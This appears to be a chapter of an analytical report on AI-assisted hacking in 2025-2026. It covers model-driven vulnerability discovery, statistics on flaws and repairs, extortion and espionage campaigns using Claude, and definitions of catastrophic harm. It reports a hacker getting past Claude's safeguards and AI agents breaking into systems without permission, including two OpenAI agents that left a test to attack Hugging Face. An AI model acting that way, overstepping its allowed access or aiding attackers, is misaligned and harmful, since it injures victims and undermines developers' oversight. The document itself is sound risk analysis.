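Google's AI agent Big Sleep was searching for software flaws before the 2025 hacking reports appeared. In July 2025 the company announced that Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that attackers were preparing to use. A month later DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched real programs for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists' systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs.

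General-purpose models soon did similar work without a purpose-built system. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

Mythos Preview added the ability to build exploits reliably. Carlini and colleagues report that it found and exploited flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this and attributes the ability to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, other developers will probably give their models the same ability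 by making them more useful to ordinary programmers.

Anthropic therefore did not release Mythos Preview to the public at first. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected technology companies and open-source developers access so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. It also committed $100 million in usage credits. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic had merged the programme into a system with three levels of access by October 2026.

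Most of the performance figures come from Anthropic, but outsiders have checked several parts of the account. AISI's tests also showed a large jump in hacking ability. Six security firms, paid by Anthropic, have reviewed a sample of the flaws found by Claude models and confirmed most of them. The people who maintain the affected programs are more independent, and their verdicts vary. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts how Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos Preview and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Curl is unusually well examined, so it may be a harder test than most programs. The evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws is strong, but the evidence on how many of the thousands of findings matter is weaker.

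### New flaws in attackers' hands

The zero-day exploit that Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 took advantage of a logic error much like the one in Alder's portal. The exploit let an attacker skip the second login check in a popular open-source tool for managing computers. Several well-known criminal groups had planned to use it together against many victims.

Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code. That style is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a criminal could find a flaw alone and then ask a model to write the code. Google has high confidence that AI helped with both. The type of flaw is consistent with that, because models are better than older scanners at spotting a mistaken assumption about whom to trust.

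The attack may have failed because Google found the exploit and told the tool's maker before the criminals could use it widely. The exploit bypassed only the second check, so the criminals also needed a valid username and password for every victim. They had completed the first two steps, finding a flaw and building an exploit, but we can't tell from this case how many victims they would have reached.

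The hacktivist GTG-50029 went further and used the WordPress exploit against real victims. GTG-50029 was active in the spring of 2026, so criminals and activists seem to have reached this point at about the same time.

State-linked groups have also been searching for flaws. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive requests to a model to analyse known flaws and test exploits for them. The Hunan group with undergraduate members, which Anthropic calls GTG-10007, ran exploit research continuously. Students could hardly have done this by hand while attending classes. The danger from such research depends less on the effort involved than on how many working exploits it produces and whether anyone uses them.

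Anthropic argues that commentators pay too much attention to AI-written exploits and that attackers gain more from AI's help throughout an operation. Its 2026 cases support this, though only for models weaker than Mythos and Fable.

### Twice as many flaws, and how many attacks

Public databases give each published flaw a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker listed 97,664 the next morning, more than double the 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers believes that AI searches for flaws account for most of the growth.

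According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, about 1.4%. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws has grown as fast as the total. Applied to the second tracker's totals, that share gives about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 (1.4% of 48,150) and about 1,370 so far in 2026 (1.4% of 97,664).

Other counts show a smaller increase. Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that the number of published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). On those figures, the share of flaws confirmed as exploited fell by about a third (1.37 / 2.05 ≈ 0.67).

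Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) uses a narrower count. According to the news site The Record, it found 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by about two-thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, which may be based on a different comparison period.

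| Who counted | Published flaws | Exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 100,222 in 2026 by 13 November | A steady share of about 1.4%, which implies roughly twice as many as in 2025 |
| Talos | Up 105% in a year | Additions to the US government's list up 37% |
| Google | From 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August | 141 in eight months, up about two-thirds per month on 2025 |

VulnCheck's share implies about ten times as many exploited flaws as Google counts, so the organisations clearly define "exploited" differently, and it makes little sense to combine one's total with another's share. But all of them found an increase, and the number of exploited flaws probably rose by at least a third and at most doubled.

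These figures don't measure the number of victims, because they include each flaw once whether attackers use it on one company or 10,000. They also don't show that attackers are exploiting the flaws AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July 2026 VulnCheck estimated that attackers had exploited about 1% of those flaws, and that one of its researchers thought AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

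Google attributes the rise in exploitation mainly to attackers turning known flaws into exploits faster, and sees few signs of a surge in new zero-days. The exploit_agent system also turns known flaws into exploits. Finding more flaws leads to more patches, and each patch gives attackers a clue about how to attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

### What the repair figures cover

Anthropic publishes a running account of the flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. Some of the most-quoted evidence that repair is failing comes from VulnCheck's critical review of that account. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, which means about 4% of the 5,083 were marked as fixed.

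Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, updated on 2 November, gives a higher rate of about 12%, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched. According to Cornelißen's comparison of the two figures, 217 counts the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. The 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The higher figure is therefore the better measure of how many flaws have a repair available, though neither figure shows how many users have installed the repairs.

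VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also compares the 217 repaired findings with all 37,966 findings, which would be a repair rate of 0.6%. This comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because Anthropic has not yet told them about most of the findings. The 37,966 are everything the models suspected before anyone checked. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

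The firms concentrated on findings that looked serious, so the 94.2% rate may not hold for the other 31,590. The rate also counts real bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers see no reason to fix. Maintainers received 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review. Some of those will be false alarms with nothing to repair, which makes the repair rate look worse than it is.

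VulnCheck misreads the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports are pending. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as Anthropic's own entries that turned out to describe the same bug. If somebody else already knew about an issue, the finding counts as withdrawn, and Anthropic had withdrawn only 419 findings for any reason. It is still plausible that others are finding the same flaws, but the duplicates are not evidence of it.

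*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May, of which 97 had been patched. Over the next five months or so, the patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic reported about 21 new flaws a day, and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

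Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and inflated reports waste their time. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws critical or high, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. VulnCheck found that of 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's newer scanning service, curl had rejected 19, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine. Since late October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly because its maintainers cannot handle the number arriving privately.

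Both critics have competing services. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, and Cornelißen runs a small AI search that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, of which 80% are now fixed. Cornelißen attributes this to careful checking before each report. If that is right, the low repair rate for the flaws Anthropic reported is partly due to how it reports them, and a slower, more selective process might get more flaws fixed per hour of maintainers' time.

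Repair can also be much faster when the finder owns the software, because a company can order its own staff to make repairs. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a flaw in a widely used program, so the totals are not comparable. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so the public figures cover the part of the programme where repair is likely to be slowest.

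### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. Every program that relies on a weak encryption method is affected and eventually has to replace it, whereas a flaw in Alder's scheduling program affects the companies that use it and can be repaired with an update.

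In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI name no algorithms and describe no methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards institute NIST adopted to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

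On 2 December, the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three federal bodies, including the agency, said in a statement the same day that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments. Both could be true if the weaknesses make encryption easier to break but still too expensive for most attackers. A state might also store intercepted messages now and decrypt them once the attack becomes cheaper.

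Outsiders cannot test the discoveries while the methods remain secret, but Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic published in July, described earlier work in which researchers using Mythos Preview seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

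The blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the secret key. An attack that only makes a cipher somewhat easier to break is harder to verify, because nobody can run it to the end.

Of the four steps, the public knows only that the companies have taken one, finding weaknesses. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. The main worry is that somebody else will find the same weaknesses. The joint statement is unclear on whether the two companies found the same ones. If they did, within months of each other, a third laboratory could find them too, and keeping the methods secret would only delay this.

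### Whether repair can keep up

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing because it believed AI could give defenders a lasting advantage. Carlini and colleagues compare language models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mainly help attackers but which now help protect much of the world's open-source software. A developer can also search its own code before releasing it, so attackers never can exploit the flaws it finds.

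Talos adds that old code contains a limited number of flaws, so it expects the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through that code. How much repairs help depends on how many flaws a program has. Repairing 45 serious flaws leaves an attacker with much less to find if the program has 50, but barely changes the attacker's chances if it has 5,000.

The objection is that defenders benefit only after somebody installs a patch, while an attacker can use a flaw as soon as an exploit works. In May 2026, Anthropic itself said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check reports and to write and distribute patches. Installing them takes even longer. Alder may wait for a quiet weekend to update its scheduling program, and a hospital may own a scanner whose maker no longer supplies updates. Carlini and colleagues accept that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if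 AI companies release models carelessly, and that the transition may be "tumultuous regardless".

Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details after about 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others. The 30-day deadline takes effect in January 2027. According to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Anthropic made the change because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw.

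A hypothetical attacker with a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw in any month has a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) of finding it within three months. If AI doubles the monthly chance to 10%, the three-month chance rises to 27%, but repairing the flaw within one month cuts it to 10%. The shorter deadline therefore makes users safer if it makes maintainers work faster, but if they are already working as fast as they can, the deadline gives every attacker the details of a flaw that still has no patch. The growing backlog suggests that maintainers of many open-source projects are already close to that limit.

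Restricting the strongest models gives defenders a head start, but it may last only four to seven months, which is how far AISI estimates open-weight models trail closed ones. In that time, at the pace of the past half-year, maintainers would patch about 400 to 700 of the flaws Anthropic has reported, or 9% to 15% of those still unpatched. These percentages count all flaws equally, so the head start is worth more than they suggest if maintainers fix the worst flaws first.

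More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in August 2026 that organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes that window as a matter of months. Several signatories sell AI or security products, but the repair figures give their warning some support.

Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more probably varies with the kind of software. Mozilla and Microsoft have paid staff who can repair flaws quickly and products that can update themselves, so they may already be gaining more from AI than their attackers are. Volunteer projects receive reports of flaws faster than they can fix them. Organisations that install updates months late are in the worst position, because attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs, and AI has shortened the time they need to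 exploit it.

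## Serious harm and catastrophic harm

The damage from a hack depends on what the intruder takes or disrupts and on who relies on it, so finding a flaw or breaking into an empty server does no damage in itself. Serious harm here means substantial damage to identifiable victims, such as mass theft of records, extortion or interrupted services. If an intruder copies Alder Freight's customer database and demands $200,000 for it, Alder has suffered serious harm. Catastrophic harm means damage above the thresholds that laws and AI companies' safety frameworks set in deaths or money. These thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred or more, so the same attack can be catastrophic under one definition and not under another.

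### Four definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and which safeguards those abilities require. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". It also defines two levels of hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to larger cyber operations by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches Critical if it can build working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

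In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, as a precaution, because OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Anthropic's Mythos Preview comes close to meeting part of OpenAI's definition of Critical because it produced exploits for every major operating system and browser, though it failed to attack Linux from another machine. OpenAI's levels don't apply to other companies' models.

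The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a single level for help with cyberattacks. A model reaches this level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". The framework gives no figure for "severe". In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for this level but had not reached the level itself.

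The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, provided that a model directly caused the harm and it would not have happened otherwise. The versions in force in 2025 had no formal threshold for hacking. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its third safety level because of concerns about biological and similar weapons, so that level is not evidence of what the model could do inside a network.

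These levels describe a model's abilities, so a model rated High may never have caused any harm, while a lower-rated one can still help a criminal empty a hospital's database.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and has by far the lowest thresholds. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as extortion or theft with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

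### NotPetya against each threshold

In June 2017 hackers from Russian military intelligence hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program, NotPetya, spread by itself between networks and made computers unusable far beyond Ukraine, including at the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. The attack involved no language model, but it is a useful test of the definitions because many people would call it a catastrophe.

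| Definition | Money threshold | Would $10 billion be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than $1 billion in property, in one incident | Yes, if the losses count as property and no human meaningfully supervised the model |
| OpenAI's framework | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No, it is at most 5% of the threshold if "hundreds" means at least $200 billion |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | No, unless a smaller amount also qualifies |
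| Google DeepMind's framework | No figure | Nobody can tell from the text |

Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an attack like NotPetya and still disagree on whether it was catastrophic. The claim that current models cannot cause a catastrophe is much bolder under California's figure than under OpenAI's.

Even the "yes" for California is uncertain. Much of NotPetya's cost was lost business, which may not count as damage to property. The law also requires a single incident, and cheap, automated crime is likely to do its damage through many smaller ones. If criminals used AI to rob 5,000 companies of $200,000 each, the victims would lose $1 billion in total, but no single break-in would come near the threshold.

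A ransom demand can be a poor guide to the cost of an attack, as a second case without known AI involvement shows. In February 2024 criminals used a stolen password to enter Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments, through a remote-access page that had no second login check. Pharmacies and hospitals across the country could not process claims for weeks. The parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a ransom of $22 million and put its own costs for the year at about $3.1 billion, roughly 140 times the ransom. The criminals also stole data on about 190 million people, but most of the immediate cost came from the interruption.

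### The condition of no human oversight

SB 53's cyberattack clause applies only when an AI model acts without human supervision. If military hackers used a model to build and launch another NotPetya and approved each step, the attack would fall outside the clause, even if it caused ten times the law's damage threshold.

Most of the campaigns reported since 2025 do not meet this condition. A criminal directed GTG-2002's extortion, and operators approved the main steps in GTG-1002's espionage. But the law does not define "meaningful", and a court might doubt that an operator who spent two minutes on four hours of Claude's work was meaningfully supervising it. The exploit_agent system, as Google describes it, fits the condition better because it needs no human approval once it is running, but nothing published suggests that it caused damage on the required scale.

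Accidents during testing may fit even better. According to El Sol de México's *Anthropic revela que su IA accedió sin permiso a sistemas informáticos*, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its AI had entered three organisations' systems without permission. The attack on Hugging Face also began in a test, which two OpenAI agents left on their own initiative. A law written around such events is a poor guide to how much damage people can do with a model that follows their instructions.

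### Extortion in 2025 and 2026

GTG-2002's victims included a defence contractor, a financial institution and several healthcare providers. According to Anthropic, the criminal took Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and export-controlled defence documents, then gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and a few were higher.

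Anthropic reports what the criminal demanded but not whether anyone paid. If all 17 organisations had paid $500,000, the criminal would have received $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's threshold. The victims' full costs could be much higher, since they had to investigate the theft and warn patients, and may also face lawsuits. But the criminal threatened to publish data and didn't lock computers, so the attacks probably didn't cause the kind of interruption that made the Change Healthcare attack so expensive.

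The thefts by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters in 2026 were larger. Anthropic describes several criminals who used their own tools but followed the same steps. They found or stole a working password or key, went straight to customer databases and threatened to leak the contents. When the victim sold software to other businesses, they used its systems to reach those businesses' data too.

Anthropic's descriptions of the victims range from completed theft to boasting:

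| Victim | What Anthropic reports | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A technology provider | Over a terabyte taken, with details of millions of payment cards and hundreds of thousands of national ID numbers | Theft |
| A software provider | Data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers | Theft |
| Another software provider | Data from thousands of customer organisations | Theft |
| More than 40 companies | Over 2,100 sets of login tokens | Theft of tokens, which could open further systems |
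| An airline | Systems holding tens of millions of passenger records | Access, with no theft reported |
| An energy company | Control over the current of car chargers in customers' homes | The attackers' own claim |

The attackers put the technology provider's data on a public website to pressure it into paying, so outsiders could see that the theft was real. The airline case is much harder to assess, because an intruder who can open a database of 30 million passengers may copy all of it, a sample or nothing. The claim about the chargers would be the most alarming in the table if true, because it concerns physical equipment in people's homes. However, Anthropic does not report that the extortionists ever changed a charger's current, and they stood to gain from exaggerating what they controlled.

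At the software provider with thousands of affected customers, the attacker used Claude to understand the company's login systems, create keys with broad permissions and build tools that exported data from many customers at once. The attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies while robbing and extorting them.

One theft could also provide resources for the next. The attackers took a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain that they broke into. The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords also ran an online shop for stolen payment cards, with a map of the cardholders' addresses. That criminal's collection included about 400,000 telecom customer records with bank details. But the collection drew on several French data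 leaks, so including it in a total of AI-assisted thefts could count data that somebody else had stolen without AI.

Anthropic reports no ransom payment in any of these cases, nor any payment to GTG-50020, the group that later pursued an unreleased Claude model. That group sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million, either from one victim or from buyers on criminal forums, for about 26 gigabytes of data taken from that victim. Anthropic describes this as part of the group's history of attacking hotel-booking and financial companies and does not explain how much AI contributed.

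Reports from outside Anthropic suggest that such cases continued into the autumn. El Economista's *Ciberdelincuentes usan IA para atacar con ransomware a una organización mexicana* (2026) describes how a criminal working with the ransomware group The Gentlemen connected an AI assistant to victims' systems through MCP, in a campaign that reached more than two dozen organisations in six countries. In the same month, The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reported that an attacker had entered the control panels of 429 websites and taken records from four Ukrainian organisations. The gap between these figures again shows that counting every system an attacker can open as a theft is misleading.

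### The Mexican government records

The largest reported theft, by number of records, began in December 2025. Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, was searching for publicly visible traces of current attacks when it found a hacker's long conversations with Claude about Mexican government networks. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) describes Gambit's first account, published in February 2026. According to Gambit, the hacker took 150 gigabytes of data from the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and Monterrey's water utility. The data included voter records, government employees' passwords and documents related to 195 million taxpayer records.

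In April, Gambit followed this with a technical report, which Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* summarises. It lists 15.5 million vehicle registrations and 3.6 million records of property owners among the stolen data. The attack lasted two and a half months, compared with roughly one month in the first account. More than 1,000 prompts led to over 5,000 commands, and Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote hacking activity to Claude. The hacker also built a program that sent material from 305 internal servers through an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 reports that the hacker then gave to Claude.

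The 195 million records cannot each describe a different living person, because Mexico has about 130 million people. They presumably include companies, duplicates and people who have died. If the 150 gigabytes contained nothing but these records, each would take up about 770 bytes, enough for a name, an address, a taxpayer number and a few other details, but not for a complete tax file. The figure is plausible for short database entries, but it doesn't show whether the database itself was copied or only documents that refer to it.

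The Mexican authorities did not confirm the theft. The electoral institute had found no breach or unauthorised access in recent months, according to Claims Journal. Jalisco's government denied a breach of its systems and said only federal networks were affected. The tax authority did not immediately comment, though Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico*, a security vendor's blog post, lists it among the bodies that denied a breach. Officials had announced in December that they were investigating breaches at several public institutions, but it is unclear whether these were connected to the theft.

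The AI companies' statements support part of Gambit's account. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and acknowledged that the hacker had got past Claude's safeguards. Somebody therefore very likely used Claude against these networks, but Anthropic's response does not confirm how much data left them. OpenAI also banned accounts but said its tools had refused to comply. That conflicts with Gambit's finding that ChatGPT advised the hacker on moving through networks, though perhaps not with the 2,597 reports, since a request to summarise a document can look harmless.

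Gambit had a reason to want attention, because it announced $61 million in funding the day it published. But it reconstructed the attack from the attacker's conversations, independently of the model's developer. Nobody outside Anthropic has done this for GTG-1002. There is strong evidence that an intrusion took place, but weaker evidence of exactly how much was stolen. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a public list of AI incidents, adds little because an AI wrote its summary.

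Nobody has shown what the hacker did with the records. Gambit believes the hacker wanted to obtain as many government identities as possible, which could lead to years of fraud. Its chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, also said that an attacker with this much access could have deleted the data and left the systems beyond recovery. That would have been far worse, but the hacker did not do it. The theft involved about as many records as the one at Change Healthcare, but its financial cost was not comparable because it did not interrupt services to the same extent.

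### Espionage, and intrusions that nobody finds

Spies rarely demand money from their victims. Anthropic reports that in one intrusion, the Russian group GTG-20006 took over the central account server of a North African government technology authority and copied more than 300,000 national identity records, along with registry data on over half a million companies. Anthropic also reports that the group took emails from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

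None of these thefts has a dollar value that could be compared with $1 billion. If stolen drone designs help Russia jam Ukrainian drones, people may die, but nobody could trace those deaths to a particular file. Larger thefts are known from espionage without AI. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office, about 70 times the number of identity records in the North African case. That theft has no agreed dollar value either. A threshold in deaths or money therefore misses much of the harm espionage does.

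Press accounts can also describe targets as if they were victims. Otto (2026) writes in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the Russian campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared in the group's planning and reconnaissance as well as in live operations, so the number of break-ins may be lower.

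Other errors make the known total too low. Gambit found the Mexican case because the hacker's conversations were publicly accessible, and AWS could study the FortiGate attacker for a similar reason. A more careful attacker using an open-weight model would have left no such traces. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody knows how much higher the real number is.

This uncertainty matters more for catastrophes still in preparation than for those that have already happened. Everybody would notice an attack that stopped hospitals across a country, even if nobody knew that an AI had helped. But attackers can have access to a power company's network for years without anyone noticing. NotPetya depended on hidden access to the maker of the accounting software, and a count of damage would have missed that access until the attackers used it.

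### What it means to contribute

Suppose an intruder uses Claude to copy Alder's database on Monday but could have done the same by Friday with ordinary scripts. Anthropic's 2023 wording would exclude the loss, because it would have happened anyway. Under California's wording, Claude may still have contributed materially, since it did much of the work. Under Google's wording, the measure is the expected harm the model added, which here is whatever harm a four-day delay would have spared Alder.

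The answer changes if the intruder had time to attack only one company by hand but robbed 30 with Claude. Claude then made 29 extra thefts possible, but any one of the 30 victims might have been the company the intruder would have robbed anyway. A test applied to one victim at a time could therefore find that Claude was not necessary for any particular theft, so its contribution has to be assessed across the whole campaign.

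Another difficulty is that attackers can substitute one model for another. If five companies offer equally capable models, each can argue that an attacker would have used one of the other four, which would mean that none of them contributed to a catastrophe that required such a model. SB 53 partly addresses this problem. It excludes information that the public could have found in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a general-purpose AI model, such as a rival's chatbot.

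The useful comparison for judging whether current models as a whole are dangerous is likewise with a world without such models, not with a rival's model.

Claude did 75% of the remote hacking activity in the Mexican case, but it was not necessarily responsible for 75% of the harm. Gambit found that the hacker exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities, so other intruders might have got in as well. In late January 2026, while the campaign was still under way, a group calling itself Chronus leaked 2.3 terabytes of data from Mexican public bodies, including the tax authority. If the two thefts covered some of the same taxpayers, those people's details would have been exposed even without Claude's help.

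### Whether the totals show an effect

If AI has greatly increased the damage from hacking, the increase should eventually appear in national or worldwide figures. Two changes in Verizon's 2026 review would fit such an increase. Exploited software flaws were the starting point of 31% of breaches, overtaking stolen passwords for the first time in the review's 19 years, and attackers with AI race to exploit newly patched flaws. Breaches involving an outside supplier rose by 60%, to 48% of the total, and the ShinyHunters affiliates robbed companies through their software suppliers.

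But Verizon does not estimate what share of breaches AI caused, and companies' growing dependence on suppliers could explain part of the change. Verizon's data are from 2025, so they exclude most of the Mexican case and all of the ShinyHunters thefts of 2026. IBM's more recent figure for breaches involving AI also does not measure how much harm AI added.

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, roughly 8% less than in 2024, while the number of victims that ransomware groups claimed rose by about half. The average payment per claimed victim therefore fell by nearly 40% (0.92 / 1.5 ≈ 0.61). This could be because AI let criminals attack many smaller companies that have less to lose, because more victims refused to pay, or because the groups padded their lists. The totals fit each explanation equally well.

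The yearly totals are also too coarse to reveal a single campaign. If each of GTG-2002's victims had paid $500,000, the resulting $8.5 million would have been about 1% of the year's payments, far less than the ordinary change from one year to the next. Doubling the total would have taken about a hundred campaigns of that size. The flat figures for 2025 are good evidence against a huge increase in AI-driven ransom payments that year, but they cannot rule out dozens of successful campaigns. They also leave out espionage, stolen records for which nobody paid a ransom, and the cost of interrupted services. To measure AI's share, investigators would need to know how many victims the same gangs had robbed before adopting AI, which these totals don't show.

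## The argument that current models are not catastrophically dangerous

The thefts and extortion of 2025 and 2026 do not refute the claim that current models are not catastrophically dangerous, because the damage stayed below the level of a catastrophe. That may be because the models are too weak to cause one, or because developers are blocking dangerous users. The claim will stop being true when the models improve, if weakness is the reason, or when somebody gets past the developers, if blocking is.

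### Who has made the judgment

An early version of this argument appears in Sam Bowman's *The Checklist* (September 2024), an essay about what an AI developer must do as its models approach human ability. Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote that the company was preparing for "high-stakes concerns that are yet to arise in full", but warned that things were probably more urgent than they appeared.

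Bowman expected Anthropic to need its third safety level for its "first deployments with non-negligible catastrophic risk". Anthropic was then releasing models under the second level, so his wording implies that their catastrophic risk was negligible. Eight months later, the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4, though not because of hacking. By Bowman's standard, Anthropic had stopped treating catastrophic risk as negligible before it published either of its 2025 hacking cases.

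*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the next, more formal version of the argument. It rated the risk that Opus 4 would act against its developers' intentions and so contribute to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not completely negligible". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, saw additional evidence and accepted the rating, though it doubted parts of the argument.

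Bowman and colleagues published their assessment on 28 October 2025, about six weeks after Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign and 16 days before it told the public. The campaign is compatible with their assessment because they asked what Claude might do on its own initiative, and in the campaign Claude was doing what its operators wanted.

### What a "low" rating covers

Anthropic has since published such assessments regularly. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates four dangers: sabotage by the model itself, automated research that moves too fast to manage, known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and new kinds of such weapons. It does not rate hacking by people. Anthropic's separate assessment of Opus 4.6 explicitly excludes threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role.

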